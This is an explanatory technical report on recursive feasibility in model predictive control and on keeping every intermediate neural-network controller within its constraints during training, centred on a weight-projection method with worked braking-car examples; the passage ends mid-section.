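# Recursive feasibility and safety by induction for neural network policies trained on rollout checks

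## What do recursive feasibility and safety by induction mean?

Recursive feasibility and safety by induction both guarantee that a controller will keep respecting its limits, for example by stopping a car before it hits a wall or keeping a reactor below a set temperature. Recursive feasibility means that if the controller has a permitted action at one time step, it will also have one at the next, and therefore at every later step. Safety by induction means that the first version of a learned controller respects the limits and each training update provably preserves this, so every later version respects them too.

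Recursive feasibility is the assurance that a controller will never reach a state from which no acceptable plan exists. The idea comes from model predictive control, which the process industries have used since the 1980s. In this method, the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, measures the system's new state, and plans again. The phrase "safe by induction" is much newer. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) uses it for a way of training neural networks in which every intermediate network, not only the last one, satisfies the safety constraints.

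Intermediate networks matter because they often control real systems. A robot that learns from its own experience runs whatever network it has at the time, so a bad update halfway through training can cause damage even if the final network would have been good.

### Policies, rollouts and safety metrics

A policy is a rule that maps the state of a system to an action. For a car, the state might be its position and speed, and the action how hard it brakes. If the state at time step k is xₖ and the action is uₖ, the system moves to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ), where f describes the physics. The policies here are neural networks, alone or added to a simpler controller, and the weights θ are the numbers that define the network. Training changes the weights a little at a time, and θₜ is their value after t updates. The index t is separate from k, which counts time steps while one fixed policy runs the system.

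A constraint is a condition that the state must satisfy, written as h(x) ≤ 0. If there is a wall at position 15 and the car's position is p, then h = p − 15. Actions have limits too, since the brakes have a maximum force.

A rollout is one run of a policy from a starting state, in a simulator or on the real system. A safety metric g assigns a number, or a list of numbers, to the policy's weights θ, and the constraint holds when g(θ) ≤ 0. For the car, g could be the furthest position it reaches during a rollout, minus 15. This is called a rollout-based constraint because there is no convenient formula for computing g from the weights, so someone has to run the policy. Cao and colleagues work in this setting, where they can evaluate g for any weights but have no formula for its slope. The metric is only as reliable as the rollouts used to compute it. For example, if they last ten steps, g doesn't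 measure whether the constraint holds at the eleventh.

Someone who calls a policy "safe" may therefore be making any of these claims:

- There is no violation now: h(xₖ) ≤ 0 in the present state.
- There will be no violation later in the episode, with the weights held fixed: h(xⱼ) ≤ 0 for every step j from k onwards.
- There will be no violation after the next update: the policy with weights θₜ₊₁ will also keep h ≤ 0 throughout its run.

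A car one step from the wall at high speed satisfies the constraint now but will soon violate it. Recursive feasibility addresses this problem by extending safety from the present state to the rest of the run. Training adds a second problem, because a policy that always stops in time may no longer do so after a single update. Safety by induction addresses this by extending safety from one set of weights to the next.

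### A car that brakes too late

A car at position 10 is moving at speed 5 towards a wall at position 15. Its brakes can reduce its speed by at most 1 unit per unit of time, and its controller acts every 0.1 units of time. The units can be metres and seconds. The time step, braking limit and position limit match the small test system on which Cao and colleagues try their method. If the car brakes as hard as it can from the first moment, then after k steps its speed is 5 − 0.1k and its position is 10 + 0.5k − 0.005k². The following table shows this run, ignoring the wall in the last row.

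| Step | Speed v | Position p | p + v²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.000 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 14.500 | 22.5 |
| 11 | 3.9 | 14.895 | 22.5 |
| 12 | 3.8 | 15.280 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 0.0 | 22.500 | 22.5 |

The car hits the wall at step 12, but a 10-step rollout ends at 14.5, half a unit short of the wall. A metric built on that rollout gives g = −0.5, so the policy passes the check. The policy already brakes fully, and any other policy would hit the wall at least as soon. The collision was therefore unavoidable from the starting state, but ten steps were too few to show it.

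The last column of the table shows how to fix the check. Under full braking, a car at speed v stops in v units of time at an average speed of v/2, so it travels v²/2. It would therefore come to rest at p + v²/2, and this sum stays the same from one step to the next under full braking. The check should therefore also require p + v²/2 ≤ 15 at the last state of the rollout. At step 10, the car has 0.5 units of room but needs 8, so the check correctly fails. The condition would also have failed at step 0, when the car had 5 units of room but needed 12.5. At position 10, the fastest speed from which the car can still stop in time is the square root of 10, about 3.16.

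A longer rollout would do just as well for full braking, because the car stops from speed 5 within 50 steps. But no fixed length is enough for every policy. For example, a policy might never brake and let the car creep along at speed 0.1. The car then covers 0.01 per step, so a 100-step rollout from position 10 ends safely at 11, even though the car would drive through the wall just after step 500.

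At position 11 and speed 0.1, the creeping car easily satisfies the stopping-distance condition, because the brakes would stop it within 0.005 units. The condition establishes that a safe continuation exists, but not that this policy will follow it. Something else has to ensure that the car follows one, such as a planner that imposes the same condition at every step, or a backup controller (a simple controller already known to be safe on a stated set of states) that takes over in time.

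*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for this gap. A state is initially feasible if some policy satisfies the constraints over the stretch of future that the designer has chosen to check. It is endlessly feasible if the check still has a solution at every later step, whichever of those policies the controller follows. The paper draws the same distinction for a single policy, so it can describe where a half-trained network is safe as well as where an ideal controller would be. In this report, a single policy's "feasible region" means the states from which that policy never violates the constraints.

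Their test case is also a braking car, with steps of 0.1 seconds and brakes that can slow it by 10 metres per second every second. They gave a model predictive controller the constraint "no collision in the next n steps" and varied n. With a short horizon, some runs ended in crashes that earlier braking, from the same starting states, would have prevented. With n = 10, such crashes almost disappeared. Whether ten steps are enough depends on how long the system needs to get out of danger. Ten steps of full braking reduce the speed of their car by 10 metres per second, but reduce the speed of the car in the table by only 1.

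They also examined a network during training, under the same ten-step constraint. After 10 iterations, there were states from which the network had no violation within ten steps but was certain to have one later. After 10,000 iterations, its feasible region was close to that of the optimal controller. Yang and colleagues attribute the early failures to insufficient training, which seems right, but a ten-step check alone could not have distinguished the two networks in those states.

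They prove in general that a short horizon causes two problems. Too many states count as feasible, because the check misses collisions that are certain but distant. The controller is also free to drive aggressively early on, so the car leaves states from which it could still have stopped. As the horizon lengthens, the set of initially feasible states shrinks and the set of endlessly feasible states grows, until the two are equal. The stopping-distance condition makes them equal without a longer horizon. In their car's units, the condition is v²/20 ≤ d, where d is the distance to the obstacle.

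### Invariant sets

If the car is in the set of states with p + v²/2 ≤ 15 and v ≥ 0 and brakes fully, it is still in the set at the next step. (This assumes that the brakes release the instant the car stops, so that it doesn't roll backwards.) A set that the system never leaves under a given policy, once inside, is called an invariant set for that policy. A set is control invariant if, in each of its states, some permitted action keeps the system inside. The largest control invariant set within the constraints contains every state from which permitted actions can keep the system within the constraints forever.

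The lecture notes *Recursive feasibility* work through a simple system with a position and a speed, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. In each step, the position changes by the speed plus 0.4 times the input, and the speed changes by the input. The system starts at position −1 with speed 1, and a model predictive controller plans three steps ahead, with no extra condition on the last state. If inputs can be up to 0.3 in size, the planning problem has a solution at every step. If they can only be up to 0.25, the first planning problem has a solution, but after the controller carries out the first action, the next problem has none.

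Under the hardest braking, the positions are −0.1, 0.55, 0.95 and then 1.1. The controller checks only the first three, which are all within the limit. One step later, the check includes 1.1, but by then no input can prevent the violation.

To find the largest control invariant set, the notes start with the full square of allowed states, which has area 4, and remove every state from which no input leads back into the square. They then repeat this with the smaller set. The area falls to 3.19, 2.77, 2.61 and 2.59, and the fifth round removes nothing. After i rounds, the remaining states are those from which the system can stay in the square for i more steps, so the example's starting state lasts three rounds and drops out in the fourth. The final set has a corner at position −1 and speed 0.975, so the system in the example started 0.025 too fast to stay in the square indefinitely.

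A long enough horizon can sometimes make a condition on the last state unnecessary. In this example, any state that can survive four steps can survive forever. A controller that plans five steps ahead always moves to a state that can survive at least four more, so another five-step plan must exist from there. Boccia, Grüne and Worthmann prove a related general result for linear systems with convex constraints and quadratic costs in *Stability and feasibility of state-constrained linear MPC without stabilizing terminal constraints*. For any closed and bounded set of states inside the largest savable region and away from its edge, a controller with a sufficiently long horizon brings the system from every state in the set to its resting point. The required horizon depends on the system and on how close the set comes to the edge.

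Computing invariant sets quickly becomes hard as systems grow. Yang and colleagues consider it practical for systems with few dimensions and known dynamics. For larger systems, designers usually settle for a smaller invariant set that they can write down, such as one around a resting point where a simple controller is known to work.

### The shifted plan

The standard proof of recursive feasibility needs only a modest invariant set. The proof is worth going through slowly because the argument about training has the same structure.

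A model predictive controller in state x₀ searches for n actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁ and uses a model to predict the resulting states x₁, …, xₙ. A plan is acceptable if every action is permitted, every state satisfies the constraints, and the last state xₙ lies in a terminal set Ω. The designer chooses Ω beforehand so that every state in it satisfies the constraints and a backup controller can keep the system inside it using permitted actions. For the car, Ω can be the set of states that leave enough stopping distance, and the backup controller brakes fully.

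Suppose an acceptable plan exists now, and the controller applies u₀, which takes the system to x₁. We can then write down an acceptable plan from x₁ without solving anything. The new plan drops u₀, keeps u₁ to uₙ₋₁, and appends the action that the backup controller would take in xₙ. The states x₂ to xₙ were part of the old plan, so they satisfy the constraints. The only new state comes from applying the backup action inside Ω, so it is also in Ω. The new plan is therefore acceptable. By induction, if an acceptable plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

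The car example works the same way. Suppose the car is at position 10 with speed 3, so full braking would stop it at 14.5. A ten-step plan that coasts for one step and brakes fully for the other nine ends at position 12.595 with speed 2.1. Stopping from there takes another 2.205 units, so the car would stop at 14.8, and the plan is acceptable. After the coasting step, the car is at 10.3, still at speed 3. The shifted plan brakes fully for the nine steps left in the old plan and for one more. It ends at position 12.8 with speed 2, and the car would again stop at 14.8. Coasting for a second step would move the stopping point to 15.1, so no acceptable plan from 10.3 can start with coasting.

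The proof holds even if the shifted plan is a poor one. The controller can replace it with a better plan, but can always fall back on it. Schildbach, Zeilinger and colleagues use this idea in *A Method for Input-to-state Stabilization of Low-Complexity Model Predictive Controllers*. They take the plan from an imperfect controller that needs little computation and combine it with the shifted plan from the previous step, using the best weighted average of the two.

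The proof assumes that the real system reaches exactly the x₁ that the model predicted. With a gust of wind or a slightly wrong friction coefficient, the system lands near x₁ instead, and the old plan may no longer be feasible. *Once upon a time step* (2023) addresses this by deriving necessary and sufficient conditions for recursive feasibility from the effects that disturbances and model errors can have in a single time step. The design then only has to guarantee that a feasible input exists at the next step, and recursion extends this guarantee to all later steps.

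*Constrained model predictive control*, by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues (2000), is a standard reference for this area of control theory. Many controllers in use lack a terminal set but may still be recursively feasible, and Löfberg's *Oops! I cannot do it again* (2012) is about testing whether they are. Such a test searches for a counterexample, which is a state where the planning problem has a solution but the controller's chosen action leads to a state where it has none. This search is an optimisation problem with another one inside it, because the controller's action is itself the result of an optimisation. Löfberg uses bilevel programming, which handles nested problems, and Farkas' lemma, which gives a checkable proof that a set of linear inequalities has no solution.

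Recent work on learned controllers uses the same argument. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restricts a learned policy to actions after which a backup manoeuvre into a terminal set remains available. In practice, its algorithm checks the manoeuvre only at a finite set of times. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) concerns a safety filter, which corrects a controller's actions at run time by simulating several fallback policies in parallel. The paper states that a safe simulated run over a limited time certifies only that run and does not by itself ensure that the filter will find an acceptable action later. If the fallbacks are proper backup policies with invariant terminal sets, and their simulated safety margins meet a further technical condition, the fallback chosen at one step remains eligible at the next, and recursive feasibility follows by induction.

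### The induction over updates

Induction can also run over training updates, with the physics fixed and the policy changing. The first policy must be safe, meaning g(θ₀) ≤ 0, and each update must preserve safety, meaning that if g(θₜ) ≤ 0, then g(θₜ₊₁) ≤ 0. Together, these conditions give g(θₜ) ≤ 0 for every update t.

The starting condition rules out the usual practice of initializing the network with random weights. Yang and colleagues describe randomly initialized policies as unpredictable and often unsafe, with a small feasible region that grows only as training proceeds. Cao and colleagues instead add the network's output to that of a backup controller and set the network's final layers to zero, so the combined policy is initially identical to the backup controller. This method requires an existing safe controller, though it may be slow and conservative.

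For the update itself, there are broadly three ways to justify the step from θₜ to θₜ₊₁.

One can prove before training that every set of weights in some region is safe, and then keep the weights in that region throughout training. After each update, one only has to check that the new weights are still inside. This makes the induction simple, since it hardly depends on the previous policy's safety. The proof itself is hard because it has to cover infinitely many networks at once. The best policy may also lie outside the region one can certify.

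One can also compare the current safety margin with the largest change that an update could cause. Suppose the current policy stops the car at 14.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. If no weight change up to a certain size can move the stopping point by more than 0.4, then every update within that size is safe, and this can be known without running the new policy. After such an update, however, the margin might be only 0.1, so the next update must be much smaller unless a new measurement shows that more margin remains. The method depends on the bound of 0.4, and such bounds are hard to obtain for neural networks. The weight projection of Cao and colleagues takes this approach, using bounds estimated from samples.

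One can also compute candidate weights by any method, evaluate g for the candidate, and accept it if g ≤ 0 or keep the old weights otherwise. This test doesn't require a theory of how g depends on θ, but it does require running the candidate. Running an unsafe candidate on the real machine can cause an accident, while running it in a simulator takes only computing time. Cao and colleagues add a test like this to their projection. If a candidate fails, their algorithm makes its assumptions more cautious and computes another.

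Keeping the old weights plays the same role here as the shifted plan in control. Both proofs rely on a fallback that is known to be acceptable, whatever the optimiser finds. Cao and colleagues note that an update of zero always satisfies the constraints of their projection problem because the current weights are safe, so the problem always has a solution.

A fallback is easier to keep in training than in a moving car, though. The car's old plan gets one step shorter at every step, so the controller needs a terminal invariant set to supply the missing action. A policy's weights stay the same unless someone changes them, so the old policy remains available without a terminal set. But this holds only while everything else stays the same too. If the road gets icy, the constraint becomes stricter, or the car begins to start from positions that nobody had considered, then g has changed, and the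 old weights may fail the new g. The old policy can then no longer be relied on as a fallback, and the induction has to begin again from a policy that is safe under the new conditions.

The induction over updates also preserves only the property that g measures. Suppose g comes from the ten-step rollout of the braking car, without the stopping-distance condition. A thousand updates could pass a strict acceptance test, and every resulting policy would satisfy g ≤ 0, but the car would still hit the wall at step 12. The induction over updates is valid here, but g ≤ 0 doesn't guarantee safety after step 10 because the metric leaves out the argument over time steps. Cao and colleagues include a version of that argument in g through Lyapunov conditions, which require a certain function of the state to fall at every step. However, they evaluate their constraints on a finite set of rollouts from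 hand-picked dangerous scenarios, which they use in place of exhaustive verification.

### Why the induction has to close

An induction works only if each step establishes everything the next step assumes. It is easy to write a training rule that looks like an induction but doesn't meet this condition.

An engineer might find the test g ≤ 0 too strict because noisy measurements cause it to reject good updates. Suppose the engineer instead accepts any candidate that is at most 0.01 worse than the current policy, so that g(θₜ₊₁) ≤ g(θₜ) + 0.01. A passenger would not notice the difference between one policy and the next, but after 100 updates the total slip can be 100 × 0.01 = 1.0. If the first policy stopped the car at the wall, at position 15, the policy after 100 updates may stop it at 16.

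The induction failed because its hypothesis was "this policy is safe" but its conclusion was only "the next policy is nearly safe", so the hypothesis was not established for the following update. A smaller slip would only delay the damage. With 0.001 in place of 0.01, it takes 1,000 updates, which is not many for a neural network.

Several repairs make the conclusion as strong as the hypothesis. The engineer can measure every candidate against the fixed limit instead of against its predecessor, which is the plain acceptance test again. If some tolerance is unavoidable, the engineer can measure it from the first policy, so that the total slip never exceeds 0.01. The tolerance can also start at 0.01 and halve with each update, so that the total stays below 0.02 over any number of updates. Starting with a margin of 1.0 and using up 0.01 per update is sound as well, but only for 100 updates.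 After that, training has to stop or someone has to show that there is margin left.

Two widely used training methods, trust region policy optimisation and its successor, proximal policy optimisation, have the risky form. They keep each new policy close to the one before it, on average over the states the policy visits. This makes training steadier but doesn't limit how far the policy drifts over many updates. Cao and colleagues note that methods of this type typically don't ensure the safety of individual trajectories during training.

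The slip can also be in the set of starting states rather than in the number g. Suppose the first policy is safe from position 10 at every speed up to 3, and each update comes with a proof that the new policy is safe up to a speed limit 0.01 lower than the previous one. After 100 updates, the guarantee covers speeds only up to 2. Every policy was safe where its proof applied, but a car that starts there at speed 2.5, which was safe under the first policy, no longer has a guarantee.

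Yang and colleagues describe a constraint that uses both inductions to prevent this kind of shrinkage. Let R be the feasible region of the current policy, the states from which it never violates the constraints. From every state in R, the new policy's next step must land in R. This condition covers only one step, but it applies again at each state the policy reaches, so by induction over time steps the new policy never leaves R. No state in R violates a constraint, so the new policy is safe from every state where the old one was safe, and possibly from others. Its feasible region therefore contains R. By induction over updates, the regions never shrink, and with a suitable choice of each new policy they converge to the largest region that any policy could achieve.

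If the car's old policy is full braking, R is the set of states where p + v²/2 ≤ 15. The new policy may then coast from position 10 at speed 3 but must brake from position 10.3, just as the planner had to. For most systems, nobody can write R as a simple formula. The usual substitute is a second neural network that estimates whether the current policy, starting from a given state, will ever violate a constraint. Yang and colleagues warn that this estimate has approximation and generalisation errors, so the estimated region may not be invariant. If it contains even one state from which the old policy would have crashed, the new policy is allowed to drive there.

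## How does projecting each weight update keep a network inside its constraints?

Cao and colleagues avoid estimating a feasible region by working on the weights instead of the states. Ordinary training proposes an update, and their method, SCPO, replaces it with the nearest update it can show to be safe. This replacement is the projection. To find the safe update, SCPO combines measurements of the safety metric with a bound on how sharply the metric can curve. In the first version, posted in December 2025, safety depends on the bound being correct. The revised version also tests each candidate before adopting it, and this test matters more than the projection.

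### The starting policy and the raw update

The policy is the sum of the backup controller and the network, π_θ(x) = π_safe(x) + φ_θ(x), and training changes only the network, φ. For control problems, Cao and colleagues also switch the network off in a small set of states around the resting point, so the backup acts alone there.

The network can still learn when its last layer starts at zero, because changing that layer immediately changes the output. The earlier layers begin to learn once the last layer is no longer zero. Cao and colleagues prefer this arrangement to a deep network that imitates the backup, because a simple controller is easier to certify.

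The policy is trained to reduce a loss L(θ), such as the average squared difference between its actions and an expert's. A plain gradient step changes the weights by d = −η∇L(θ), where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η is the learning rate. Software can compute ∇L because the loss has a formula, but it can't compute the gradient of the rollout-based metric g, so d doesn't account for safety.

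### A safe step when the slope of g is known

It helps to start with an easier problem in which someone does know the slope of g. The smoothness constant ℓ then gives an upper limit on the metric after any update Δ:

g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + ∇g(θ)·Δ + (ℓ/2)‖Δ‖²

The first two terms on the right are the straight-line approximation, and the third is the most that curvature can add to it. ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update. An update is safe if the right-hand side is at most zero.

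For example, a network with a single weight might have the metric g(θ + Δ) = −0.2 + Δ + Δ². The current policy then has a margin of 0.2, the slope is 1, and ℓ = 2. A raw step of 0.3 would bring the metric to +0.19 and break the constraint. The largest safe step solves −0.2 + Δ + Δ² = 0, so the projection cuts the step from 0.3 to about 0.171.

With many weights, the same inequality confines the update to a ball, and several constraints confine it to the overlap of several balls. The balls move whenever the weights change, so this older technique is called the "moving balls method". *Majorization-minimization procedures and convergence of SQP methods for semi-algebraic and tame programs* (2014) credits it to Auslender and colleagues. If the starting point satisfies the constraints, every later point does too. Under further conditions, the points converge to one that meets the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker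 conditions, the usual first-order test for a constrained optimum.

### Using past updates in place of the slope

SCPO replaces the missing slope with measured differences. It keeps a bank of past updates, D, together with the safety metrics measured for them, G. Suppose the bank contains an update dᵢ, and gᵢ is the metric at θ + dᵢ. Going from θ to θ + dᵢ changes the metric by gᵢ − g(θ). Some of that change comes from slope and some from curvature, and ℓ limits the part that curvature can account for. The slope along dᵢ therefore satisfies

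∇g(θ)·dᵢ ≤ gᵢ − g(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖dᵢ‖²

Now build an update as a mixture of stored ones, Δ = a₁d₁ + … + aₘdₘ, with no negative coefficients. Putting the slope limits into the earlier bound gives

g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + Σ aᵢ[gᵢ − g(θ) + (ℓ/2)‖dᵢ‖²] + (ℓ/2)‖Δ‖²

Apart from ℓ, everything on the right is a measurement or a coefficient the algorithm can choose. The algorithm picks the coefficients that bring Δ as close as possible to the raw step d while keeping the right-hand side at or below zero. Each safety metric adds its own inequality. The resulting problem is a convex quadratically constrained quadratic program, which standard solvers can solve to the global optimum. Its size depends on the number of stored updates, which can be small even when the network has many weights.

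The entries in G must be relative to the current weights. After θ changes, the algorithm must either measure a stored update again from the new θ or recalculate the displacement from the new θ to the point already measured.

In the one-weight example, suppose the bank holds only the raw candidate at 0.3. The metric rises by 0.39 between θ and the candidate, and the allowance for curvature is 0.09, so the slope could be as high as (0.39 + 0.09)/0.3 = 1.6, although it is actually 1. The largest permitted step Δ then solves −0.2 + 1.6Δ + Δ² = 0, which gives about 0.117. This is about a third shorter than the step that would be permitted if the slope were known. A candidate at 0.1 would have limited the slope to 1.2 and allowed a step of about 0.148.

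### Why every policy stays safe and the loss still falls

If the current policy is safe, the zero update satisfies the inequality, so the projection problem has a solution. Any solution keeps the right-hand side at or below zero, and the next policy's metric can't exceed it, so g(θₜ₊₁) ≤ 0. The next policy is therefore also safe, which is the inductive step over updates.

A training method could achieve all this by never changing the weights. Cao and colleagues therefore also prove that the projected step, whenever it isn't zero, points in a direction that reduces the loss. The reason is geometric. The set of permitted updates is convex and contains zero, so moving a little way from the projected step Δ* towards zero leads to another permitted update. That update can't be closer to d, because Δ* is already the closest. This is only possible if d·Δ* ≥ ‖Δ*‖². Since d = −η∇L, it follows that

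∇L·Δ* ≤ −‖Δ*‖²/η

The right-hand side is negative, so the loss falls as the weights start to move along Δ*. The full step also reduces the loss if the learning rate is below 2/M, where M is the smoothness constant of the loss.

The argument assumes that d is a plain gradient step. Many optimisers rescale the gradient separately for each weight, and the inequality then no longer relates the projected step to the slope of the loss. If the algorithm computes the gradient from a small batch of data, the result holds for the loss on that batch.

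### What the acceptance test changes

Everything so far depends on ℓ being large enough. Suppose the algorithm uses ℓ = 2 when the true value is 10. The step of 0.171, which would land exactly on the limit if ℓ were 2, can then take the metric over it, to −0.2 + 0.171 + 5 × 0.171² ≈ +0.117. (The match with the earlier step size of 0.117 is a coincidence.) The first version of SCPO assumes that ℓ is valid and has no check to catch the error if it isn't.

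The revised version adds a trust region, which caps the size of each update, and a loop that runs the acceptance test on each projected candidate. If a candidate fails, the loop raises ℓ and projects again, more cautiously. The table shows such a loop when the true metric is −0.2 + Δ + 5Δ². For simplicity, the slope is treated as known and ℓ doubles after each failure.

| Assumed ℓ | Proposed step | Measured g | Outcome |
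|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.171 | +0.117 | rejected |
| 4 | 0.153 | +0.070 | rejected |
| 8 | 0.131 | +0.017 | rejected |
| 16 | 0.108 | −0.035 | accepted |

The largest safe step here is about 0.124, so the loop ends with a step slightly smaller than that after three failures. With a correct ℓ, it would have found the largest safe step on the first attempt.

Safety now depends on the test. The algorithm accepts a policy only after measuring that g ≤ 0, so every accepted policy passes however ℓ was chosen, and the induction over updates no longer needs the smoothness assumption. The choice of ℓ still affects efficiency, because a value that is too low wastes rollouts and one that is too high leads to tiny steps.

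If g is continuous near the current weights and there is some margin left, any small enough step is safe, so the loop eventually accepts one. If the policy is exactly on the limit, there may be no acceptable step in the available directions. In that case, the algorithm has to stop after some number of attempts and keep the old weights.

A much simpler method than projection is to try the raw step and halve it until it passes. In the original example, the step of 0.3 fails and the step of 0.15 passes with g ≈ −0.028. Halving takes two measurements and gets further than the 0.117 that the projection allows from its one sample. The projection has no advantage over halving when there is only one direction to move in, but it can do better with many weights because it can combine the raw step with earlier updates to find a way around a constraint.

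Measurement noise can disrupt the projection as well as weaken the test. Suppose g is −0.005 for the current weights, but each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A new measurement will then be above zero about 31% of the time. When that happens, the weights that the algorithm has just accepted look unsafe, a zero update no longer satisfies the inequality, and the projection may have no solution. A designer can avoid this by keeping the old weights whenever the solver fails, without testing them again. The opposite error is worse, because a policy whose true metric is +0.005 can pass by luck, and the induction then continues from an unsafe policy. Adding a margin for noise reduces this risk, but an unsafe policy is more likely to pass at some point in a long training run.

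### Estimating the smoothness constant

The first version needs a good value of ℓ, and the revised version still uses fewer rollouts with one. SCPO sets its initial value of ℓ from observed slopes. Such an estimate tends to be too low, because the steepest slope in a sample can't exceed the steepest slope anywhere.

*Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) discusses a common rule for estimating the Lipschitz constant, which is a function's largest slope. The estimates approach the true constant as data accumulate, but none based on a finite sample is an upper bound on it. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the more general point that, because the constant is a maximum over the entire space, samples from only part of the space can give a lower confidence bound but not an upper one. Estimation also gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, according to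 *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017), and a neural network's weight space has very many dimensions.

In these results, ℓ limits how quickly the slope of g changes, so it is the Lipschitz constant of ∇g, which SCPO never measures directly. That seems a harder problem, if anything.

Such an estimate can easily be wrong. Suppose the metric follows −0.2 + Δ + Δ² up to Δ = 0.1 and then curves five times as sharply. Every measurement up to 0.1 agrees with ℓ = 2, so the projection proposes the same step of 0.171 as before, but the metric there is about +0.02 instead of the predicted zero.

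The same difficulty arises in safe Bayesian optimisation, which tunes a controller by trying settings that a statistical model predicts to be safe. The guarantee of SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, requires an upper bound on the norm of the unknown safety function. This bound limits how rough the function can be, so it serves much the same purpose as ℓ. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) notes that norms computed from fitted functions are too low, whereas safety requires an over-estimate.

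*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that all known earlier implementations replaced the theoretically justified uncertainty bounds with rules of thumb, usually the constant 2, and so lost all the theoretical safety guarantees. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports that an invalid bound easily leads to safety violations, while an overly cautious one can leave the algorithm with nothing new that it may try. The paper concludes that where failures are unacceptable, safety shouldn't depend on knowing such a bound. SCPO's revision follows this advice, at least where a simulator is available to run the test.

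### Metrics that are not smooth

Sometimes no valid ℓ exists. Clipping an action to a motor's limits puts a kink in the relation between weights and behaviour, as does a ReLU, a common network unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. A metric that takes the worst value over many states has a kink wherever the worst state changes. Collisions are worse, because a tiny change in the weights can decide whether a car hits a post or misses it, which changes everything that happens afterwards.

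A kink can require an arbitrarily large ℓ. Suppose the metric is flat around the current weights but rises with slope 5 once the update is longer than a. For the bound to hold, ℓ must be at least 5/(2a), which is 50 if the kink is 0.05 away and 500 if it is 0.005 away. As training moves the weights towards the kink, any fixed ℓ eventually becomes too small.

*Safe non-smooth black-box optimization with application to policy search* (2019) handles kinks by using a smoothed version of the function, estimated from random points within a small distance ν of the current one. The smoothed function's slope has a Lipschitz constant of at most √n·K/ν, where n is the number of parameters and K is the Lipschitz constant of the original function. For a network with 10,000 weights, K = 1 and ν = 0.01, this bound is 10,000, so steps based on it would be very short.

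Long rollouts cause problems even when every part of the system is smooth. If each time step enlarges a small difference in the state by a factor of 1.1, the difference is about 13,800 times as large after 100 steps. Curvature grows faster. Suppose a system starts at 1 and multiplies its state by θ at each step, and the metric is the state after 100 steps minus some limit. The metric's curvature is then 9,900 × θ⁹⁸, which is 9,900 at θ = 1 but about 113 million at θ = 1.1. An ℓ estimated from well-behaved policies near θ = 1 would be useless for a policy that has become slightly unstable.

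If the rollout has a fixed length and the dynamics are differentiable, the total cost is a smooth function of the weights, so some finite ℓ exists, even if it is too large to be practical. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) considers rollouts that never end, with a discount factor γ that makes each step count a little less than the one before. If nearby trajectories separate at an exponential rate λ > −log γ, they separate faster than the discount shrinks their effect. The total cost may then be fractal, which means that it is jagged at every scale and has no slope to estimate.

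The paper's example is one-dimensional. The next state is θ times the present one, clipped to between −1 and 1, and the cost at each step is the distance from zero. A system that starts at exactly zero stays there and has zero total cost. With θ = 1.5 and γ = 0.9, the paper's formula implies that a system starting one millionth away from zero has a total cost of at least 0.25. The paper proves a corresponding result for small changes in the weights.

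The problem may be worst near trained policies. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes earlier work by Rahn and colleagues that found closely spaced discontinuities there. It also points out that in chaotic control systems, a single update can greatly change the total reward.

How much of this affects SCPO depends on the metric. In their control experiment, Cao and colleagues calculate what happens if the new policy chooses one action and the backup controller then takes over. The network's weights influence only that one action, so their effect has little chance to compound. A metric calculated by running the new policy for the whole rollout would be affected far more.

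### Running candidates that may be unsafe

In the one-weight example, SCPO detects that the raw step of 0.3 is unsafe by running the policy that the step produces. The projection needs this measurement for information about the slope. The acceptance test may then run more candidates that fail. Running these unsafe policies is harmless only in a simulator. The claim of safety by induction applies to the policies that training adopts, not to every policy it runs.

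The closest earlier method, from *Safe Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization Using Quadratic Local Approximations* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), is stricter because it keeps every sampled point within the constraints. It assumes a limit on the slope of each constraint function and a limit on how fast the slope changes. If the current margin is 0.2 and the slope never exceeds 1.5, every point within 0.2/1.5 ≈ 0.133 of the current point is certainly safe. The algorithm makes small changes to one parameter at a time, staying inside this radius, and estimates the slope from the results. It then uses a quadratic bound much like SCPO's to determine how far it can safely move.

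In the one-weight example, a trial at 0.1 lies within the safe radius. It permits a step of 0.125, compared with the 0.117 that SCPO gets from its unsafe candidate at 0.3, even though the bound used with it allows for more curvature than SCPO's does. Longer trials can be preferable when metrics are noisy, because an error of 0.01 in the measured rise changes the estimated slope by 0.1 for a trial at 0.1, but by only 0.033 for a trial at 0.3.

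The quadratic bound is especially useful near the end of the permitted range. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the range ends at 1.5 and the current point is 1.49. The slope limit alone would let the algorithm move less than 0.007 in either direction, while the quadratic bound would let it move anywhere from 1.1502 to 1.4998.

The disadvantage of changing one parameter at a time is that each update needs one trial per parameter, plus one for the current point. That is manageable for a controller with a few settings, but a network with 10,000 weights would need 10,001 trials per update. SCPO's bank of past updates needs far fewer trials, but it contains only a few directions that happened to be proposed during training.

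Safe Bayesian optimisation also avoids running policies judged unsafe. *PACSBO* (2024), for example, tries only parameters that are safe with high probability, based on a norm estimated from data. But an estimate that is too low can lead to unsafe trials. Guo and colleagues recommend raising their constants if a trial breaks a constraint. This resembles SCPO's loop, except that in their setting the violation may already have happened on the real system. SCPO can make the same correction after a violation in simulation, provided that the simulator is accurate enough for its results to hold on the real system.

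### How learning stalls at the boundary

Cao and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it is conservative, because the projection doesn't generate new directions of improvement. The one-weight example shows the beginning of the problem. If the raw step is always 0.3 and is the only update in the bank, the projected steps are about 0.117, 0.037, 0.012 and 0.004. They shrink by roughly a factor of three each time as the weight approaches its limit of 0.171. With a single weight, this is desirable, since the limit is the best permitted value if the loss keeps pushing the weight upwards.

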